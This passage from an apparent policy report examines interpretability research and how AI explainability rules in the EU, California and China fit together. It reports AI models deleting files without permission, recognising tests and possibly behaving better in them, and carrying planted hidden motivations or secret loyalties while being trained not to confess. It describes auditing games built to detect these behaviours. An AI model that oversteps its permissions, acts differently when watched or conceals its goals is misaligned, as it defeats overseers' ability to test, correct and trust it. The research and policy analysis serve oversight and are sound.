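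Anthropic also used steering to investigate why the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic tried many patterns, so a few could have appeared to work by chance. But in transcripts without steering, the peaceful patterns also tended to be stronger, and the negative ones weaker, before destructive actions.

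Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, according to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, so these findings don't appear to have decided the release. Interpretability staff did take part in an earlier decision about letting the model work as an agent on Anthropic's internal systems. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page about the model, describes a 24-hour delay before that use, during which a team that included interpretability researchers ran about 12 quick checks.

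The wiki also quotes Anthropic's finding that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. This matters for release decisions because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took destructive actions and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive, but the company launched the model anyway.

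The clearest practical benefit of interpretability has been in finding the causes of faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. However, Anthropic studied early versions of Mythos Preview and warned that their behaviour might not fully represent the final model. A regulator auditing a released model would therefore have to require the developer to repeat the main tests on that version.

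### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can test whether interpretability helps auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone else to find it. Amodei describes an early exercise in which a "red team" introduced a flaw and several "blue teams" looked for it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei gives no success rates, so the account doesn't show how much the tools helped.

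In earlier experiments with such games, Anthropic found that the tools worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. An outside auditor might not have that data, and an accidental flaw may not come from any particular set of examples.

In a 2026 test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as asking for tips and putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors had to identify the motivation without access to the training data. Those with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Those without them succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

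That is at least a fourfold improvement, but an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an audit detects it 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. An audit that detected 80 per cent of flaws would reduce it to about 2 per cent.

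*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that used the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

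In *AuditBench*, some tools performed well on their own but didn't help the agent find more hidden behaviours. A regulator therefore couldn't approve a tool based on its test scores alone and assume that audits would improve. *AuditBench* appeared in February 2026, three months before Anthropic published its work on natural language autoencoders, so its ranking of tools may already be out of date.

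Planted flaws may also differ from real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant them through narrow extra training, and that results can vary considerably with the training method. It also notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. A developer might become very good at finding planted flaws, such as chocolate in recipes, without getting better at finding flaws that nobody intended.

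### Whether a standard could use neurons

A standard that required developers to explain the parts of a model would have to specify which parts. One candidate is the neuron, a small computing unit that adds a fixed pattern to the numbers passing through the model, in proportion to how active it is. Because neurons are part of the model, two auditors can look up neuron 2760 in layer 28 and know they are examining the same thing. Another candidate is the features in a sparse autoencoder, but these depend partly on how engineers trained the autoencoder, so the auditors would first have to agree on which autoencoder to use.

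Most researchers had stopped trying to explain models neuron by neuron. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons weren't a natural unit for people to understand. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

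In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped find the original examples, argues that the field misread them. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated jobs grow out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

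Autoencoders are often used because they describe each activation with only a few features. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that just as few neurons are enough, and had used neurons to trace circuits.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more directly in a follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They asked AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second AI model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they recovered 73 per cent of the performance that could be restored. They also found some neurons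 that did have several unrelated functions.

An auditor could repeat both tests. The first is fairly easy to pass, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text is much simpler than telling it from a passage about Utah. The second is more demanding because it checks whether the description can replace the neuron inside the model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model added "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

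Critics doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. All three commented before the November studies, which partly address Potts's objection.

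Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right because they measure different things. A researcher could describe almost every neuron and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection is that descriptions of neurons are based on the text that researchers have examined, so they may be least reliable for the unfamiliar prompts that worry a regulator most. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

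Neurons are more useful to a standard as a common reference than as a score. As Cammarata notes, the percentage of neurons explained depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations the researcher includes. A developer could therefore easily meet a rule that required explaining 90 per cent of neurons by writing vaguer descriptions.

Neurons can also help an auditor check a specific claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a developer claimed to have removed such knowledge, a regulator could ask for this kind of test as well as a low score on a hacking exam. However, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers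 trained on labelled examples.

### The case for a requirement, and the objections

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers need to look inside models because behaviour alone is unreliable evidence of deception. In his essay, he compares testing a model by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of problems, and in 2025 he expected a reliable one within five to ten years. The later findings on test awareness strengthen his argument. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves elsewhere.

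Only the developer of a closed model has access to its internals, so outsiders can't check the developer's claims about them unless the developer grants access or the law requires it.

In his essay, Amodei opposed making companies perform "brain scans" of their models, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He instead favoured making them disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Amodei isn't a neutral judge, because his company, Anthropic, would be subject to such a law and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

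Still, the methods have changed quickly enough to support Amodei's objection. In 2023 Anthropic was moving from neurons to sparse autoencoders. By 2026 it was also using written explanations of activations and publishing research on neurons again. A law requiring sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have committed developers to one method just as researchers were finding alternatives. A regulator could avoid this by specifying what the evidence must show without prescribing a method.

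That approach needs an agreed measure of success, which doesn't exist yet. Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neurons with one main function, and the 95 per cent from Tigges and colleagues measures how well descriptions predict activity. The lowest figure, the 12 to 15 per cent in Anthropic's auditing game, is the most relevant to a regulator because it is the only one that measures how often someone found the problem.

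A mandate might also reward developers for writing reports rather than understanding their models. Under the Chinese central bank's standard for credit models, an assessor can pass a model after confirming that the explanation software exists. A frontier developer could similarly submit a hundred pages of labelled features and choose the most convincing examples. *AuditBench* suggests that the staff who write such a report might find more problems if they spent that time writing better prompts.

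An auditor could make this harder by choosing the transcripts and features to examine. Outsiders could also plant flaws in some copies of a model and leave others unchanged. The developer would report how often its procedure found the flaws and how often it raised a false alarm on an unchanged copy. A rule requiring this test wouldn't become obsolete when methods change, because the developer could use neurons, autoencoders or clever prompts. But planted flaws may be unlike natural ones, and the outsiders would have to keep changing them so that developers couldn't prepare for a familiar set.

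A regulator could reasonably require developers to report those rates and the results of running their methods on an untrained network. A pass mark would be much harder to justify, because in Anthropic's own game, auditors with the best tool still missed the hidden motivation more than five times out of six.

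## Which obligations conflict, and how they could be aligned

If the EU required developers to report how often they find planted flaws, a company would want to know whether California or China would accept the same report. Governments rarely settle this for each other, so the company would have to work out for itself how its obligations relate.

Two obligations conflict only when meeting one breaches the other. Otherwise, one product can meet both. Sometimes a single artefact is enough for both, or one obligation includes everything in the other, but more often the company needs a separate artefact for each.

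| Relation | Example | What the company builds |
|---|---|---|
| One artefact serves both | Hidden marks on an AI-generated image, under the EU's labelling code and California's AI Transparency Act | One file with signed metadata and a watermark |
| One obligation includes the other | An explanation of a refused loan that meets the GDPR, which probably also answers an Article 24 request in China | One kind of letter, written to the European standard |
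| Separate artefacts meet both | The European letter, and the assessment file under the Chinese central bank's standard | A letter for the applicant and a file for the assessor |
| Meeting one breaches the other | A demand from an EU authority for records stored in China, if China refuses permission to hand them over | Nothing it adds to the product would help |

Two jurisdictions' rules can align on one duty and differ on another. PYMNTS's *EU, California Converge on AI Transparency Rules, Shifting Focus to Enterprise Governance* (2026) describes EU and California rules as converging on technology that makes AI content detectable. That is nearly true of images, but California's Act doesn't cover text, and EU and California rules on hiring have little in common.

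The different obligations most often result in separate artefacts. The vendor of the résumé tool needs a manual for European employers, material for a New York bias audit and a way to find the main reasons for a rejection in Colorado. These don't conflict, but they must all match the same version of the model. If the vendor retrains the model and updates only the manual, employers in Colorado may send applicants false reasons.

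### European explanations and China's limit on feedback

The People's Bank of China's *Evaluation specification of artificial intelligence algorithm in financial application* (JR/T 0221, 2021) seems at first to conflict with European law. It limits feedback to users, while the Court of Justice requires companies to explain how they reached a result.

But users' needs come first under the standard, and a bank can count any explanation the law requires as one of those needs. The limit then applies only to extra details such as the exact formula, which the Court of Justice did not consider an adequate explanation. Both rules therefore favour a short explanation, though for different reasons.

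Explaining refusals does create a security problem, because it can help attackers find a model's thresholds faster. Suppose a model rejects anyone whose income is below a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 64,000 yuan. An attacker who learns only whether each application succeeds can find the cut-off to within 1,000 yuan in six attempts, by halving the range each time. If the first refusal letter gives the income that would have been enough, the attacker needs only one attempt.

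The standard's limit on how often anyone can probe the model slows the first attacker but not the second. The bank could check applicants' identities before it explains anything, or base the counterfactual on something hard to fake, such as a missed payment in a credit bureau's records.

The duty to explain therefore makes the bank's security work harder, but the bank can still comply with both rules. A conflict would arise only if the bank's own design document ruled out explanations and the bank applied it to European customers. Even then, the bank could resolve the conflict by rewriting the document.

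### Trade secrets and state secrets

Trade secrets usually change who sees the information. In the EU, a company that won't show an applicant its formula has to give it to an authority or a court. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets a frontier developer redact trade secrets from its public documents. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. A company can follow both rules by keeping a full file and a redacted copy.

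State secrets are harder to deal with. SB 53 allows redactions that protect public safety or the national security of the United States, or that a federal or state law requires. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. It has no such exception for foreign law. If a large Chinese developer released a frontier model in California and China had classified part of its risk assessment, the developer could redact that part only by arguing that it was also a trade secret or that publishing it would endanger public safety.

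Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is the strongest candidate for a real conflict. It bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Suppose the EU's AI Office demands test records that a Chinese developer keeps on a server in Shanghai. If the Office counts as a law enforcement body and China refuses approval, the developer must break one law or the other.

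The EU's solution for trade secrets would not help, because the Chinese law restricts showing the file to an authority or a court. A credit bureau that kept its scoring formula in China could have the same problem in a case like CK's.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by running its European tests in Europe and keeping the records there. That doesn't help with the training records of a model built in China, and exporting those could need approval. The conflict is still hypothetical because the AI Office gained enforcement powers only in August 2026. It also depends on where a file is stored and who wants it, so it has little to do with explainability.

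### Public and confidential reports

A developer may have to publish its risk assessments in California and send fuller ones to the AI Office in confidence. These duties are compatible because confidentiality rules mostly restrict the officials who receive a report. Under SB 53, for instance, California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on internal use to staff who need to know. Those reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, but the developer can still publish its own findings.

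What a developer tells the AI Office has to agree with what it publishes in California. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its model helped testers plan a cyberattack, then publishes a summary in California that mentions only the tests in which the model refused. The summary could break Californian law, even if it looked complete to someone who hadn't seen the AI Office's version.

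Anyone in Brussels or Beijing can read what a developer publishes for California, so the most demanding publication rule affects what people learn everywhere. A company gains little by keeping its European summary short if it has already published the same results elsewhere.

### Shared words and shared methods

Most of these differences create extra work rather than conflict, and governments have tried several ways to reduce that work. The simplest is to agree on vocabulary. In 2023 European and American experts published common definitions of 65 terms in the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They postponed 41 other terms that legislators or institutions were still working on, including "deepfake" and "instructions for use". Neither list included explainability, interpretability or transparency.

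The closest entry is "opacity". Its European source distinguished between knowing how a system works as a whole, how its algorithm was turned into code, and how the program ran in a particular case. CK needed to know the last of these. Under the agreed definition, which drops these distinctions, a system is opaque when its workings are "unavailable or incomprehensible to all stakeholders". If that definition is taken literally, CK's score wasn't opaque, because the credit bureau understood it.

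The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's AI terminology added 13 terms and amended 24. It kept the words "all stakeholders" and still didn't define explainability, although its definition of trustworthy AI includes being "explainable and interpretable".

The international terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability. A draft quoted in REFRAIME's glossary describes it as a system's ability to express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way people can understand. Both the short phrases in an American refusal letter and a detailed European explanation would probably meet that definition, so regulators could all adopt it without any company having to change its product.

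Standards for explanation methods relate more directly to engineers' work. BSI describes ISO/IEC TS 6254 as guidance on explanation techniques and cites Google's What-If Tool, which lets users see how a model behaves, as an example of why such techniques are useful. But engineers in the EU, China and the United States already use many of the same techniques, including SHAP. They don't share a comparison group or a minimum standard for how faithfully an explanation must reflect the model, and voluntary guidance can't impose either.

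BSI also presents TS 6254 as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers their management of AI and doesn't prove that a particular explanation was right. ISO/IEC 12792 might be more useful for alignment because its vocabulary for describing AI systems, which Europe has adopted, could give documents from different countries the same headings.

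### Crosswalks, shared audits and accepting another law

NIST (2023) published a crosswalk with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The crosswalk is a table that matches sections of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with those of AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), goes further and credits the exercise with achieving "interoperability".

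The crosswalk between Singapore's AI Verify and the American framework is of limited help with explainability. AI Verify's explainability section appears in two of the crosswalk's 19 rows. One row covers how a company categorises its system. The other covers whether the company has evaluated the system for trustworthiness, and it lists sections from all 11 of Singapore's principles. A company that has completed the explainability section can therefore use the crosswalk to find where its results belong in the American framework, but not to judge whether they are good enough, because the crosswalk contains no tests or pass marks.

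NIST's later crosswalk for generative AI (2025) is more precise because it matches individual actions instead of broad categories. A company could use it to find existing documents faster. A similar table for credit rules would need more care, because a row that matched America's "principal reasons" with Europe's "procedure and principles actually applied" could lead a lender to assume that its American letter was enough in Europe.

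Mutual recognition would save more work, because a regulator would accept an audit done for another country. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, for example, one audit of a manufacturer's quality management can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The EU and China are not full members. The programme works because auditors check the same kind of thing, mostly against one international standard, ISO 13485.

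Explainability audits have no common basis. A European vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so there is no outside audit for New York to accept. New York's independent auditors calculate statistics on sex and race, which don't show whether a recruiter can interpret a score. Chinese bank assessors mostly check that explanation software exists. Regulators would have to agree on what an auditor should check before they could recognise each other's audits.

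A law can also accept compliance with another law, as SB 53 does for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to report to California. A developer that opts in meets the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule, and breaks state law if it doesn't. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

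This clause covers only federal rules and only incident reporting. A developer that reports a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU within five days must also report it to California if it is a critical safety incident there, even though California's 15-day deadline is longer. Legislators could extend the clause to foreign reports, but California could not make the EU share them and would have to check that both laws covered the same incidents. For example, a model's deception of its developer might be reportable in California before it causes the kind of harm that triggers a European report.

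SB 53 is more flexible about format. A developer can include the required transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card, so one public document can contain material for several governments. Other legislators may find this the easiest feature to copy, because they wouldn't have to trust a foreign regulator's judgement.

### What happened with medical devices

Medical regulators have tried to agree on principles first. The United States, Britain and Canada published ten principles for machine-learning devices in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members also include the EU and China, adopted ten of its own in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The two sets are practically identical, according to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025). The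 US FDA's page, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, now refers readers to the IMDRF version.

The principles have not produced a common application. A manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in scans still needs FDA permission in the United States, usually a certificate from an independent assessment body in the EU, and registration in China. Each application requires its own file. For example, China's 2022 review guideline calls for an algorithm research report, while the FDA's 2025 draft guidance suggests a model card to inform users.

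In April 2026, four and a half years after the original principles, the IMDRF released a more detailed draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). It covers a device's life from planning to withdrawal. The forum states that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance, doesn't explain how to prepare an application and "does not imply a convergence of regulations across jurisdictions".

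The manufacturer can still reuse much of the underlying work. The draft refers to existing international standards for quality management, risk management and software development. It also recommends tracking training data and model versions, which a manufacturer could do once and cite in all three applications. The shared principles have probably made the files more alike in content, though they remain separate.

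A shared definition can also change when it is restated. The IMDRF draft takes its definitions of explainability and interpretability from NIST, which uses "interpretability" for what an output means. The draft then restates interpretability as people's ability to understand "how the device arrives at its outputs", which is much closer to NIST's explainability. A manufacturer that relied on the restatement could explain to doctors how a tumour detector calculated a score of 0.8 when they needed to know what that score meant for the patient.

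### Four options for interpretability

For frontier models, governments could agree on a definition of interpretability, a method for studying models, a format for reporting evidence or a test of results.

| Common element | What it would make easier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Comparing laws and documents | Developers could meet it without learning more about their models |
| Method | Repeating another laboratory's work | It could become outdated quickly |
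| Evidence format | Reusing one file for several governments | Developers could fill it with weak evidence |
| Outcome test | Comparing how well different methods find problems | Governments would have to agree on which problems to plant |

A common definition of "interpretability" would have little immediate effect, because neither the safety chapter of the European code nor California's SB 53 uses the word. It is also too early for a common method, since researchers are still moving between methods based on neurons, autoencoders and written explanations.

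A common evidence format is more realistic, because governments wouldn't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. For each claim about a model's internals, the developer could record:

- the claim, such as "this model does not deliberately do badly on tests"
- the version of the model it studied
- the method, and who chose the examples
- what the same method found in an untrained copy
- how many planted flaws it found and missed, and how many false alarms it raised

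The developer could put the full record in its European Model Report and a redacted summary in its Californian system card. In China, it could use the record to answer an inspector's questions about the algorithm's mechanisms. A missing comparison or a high rate of false alarms would be easier to notice in this format than in a hundred pages of selected examples, though the format wouldn't guarantee good evidence.

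An outcome test, in which every developer had to search for planted flaws, would be more demanding, and its results would be unreliable if it used only a few flaws. Suppose a developer's method finds 15 per cent of flaws, about the same share as auditors found in Anthropic's exercise. In a test with 20 independent flaws, it would have about a 7 per cent chance of finding six or more, and regulators could then mistake it for a method twice as good. Regulators could reduce this problem by sharing the cost of a larger test, but a developer would be more likely to learn about the flaws in advance if more people had access to them.

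The best reason to keep the regimes different is that no one yet knows which audits work. If three regulators used different methods, each with a 15 per cent chance of finding a flaw, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would find it 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85³). If they all used the same method, a weakness in it could make them all miss the same flaws, and the chance could stay close to 15 per cent. The benefit of variety would be smaller than this calculation suggests, because a flaw hard to find with one method is often hard to find with another.

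A common rule might also address explanations to the regulator, the reader governments find easiest to accept. Al-Maamari, who favours rules that take account of local conditions, finds that China's centralised approach limits public transparency and outside oversight. A rule that China would accept might therefore leave out the public report that California requires. In credit, a similar compromise could replace the right to a personal explanation with a file for an assessor.

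Both arguments are stronger against a common method or rule than against a common format. Regulators could run different tests, report the results under the same headings and keep their own rules on who sees them. They would still disagree about what to look for. For example, one of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* is secret loyalty to a country, and US and Chinese officials would probably worry about different countries.
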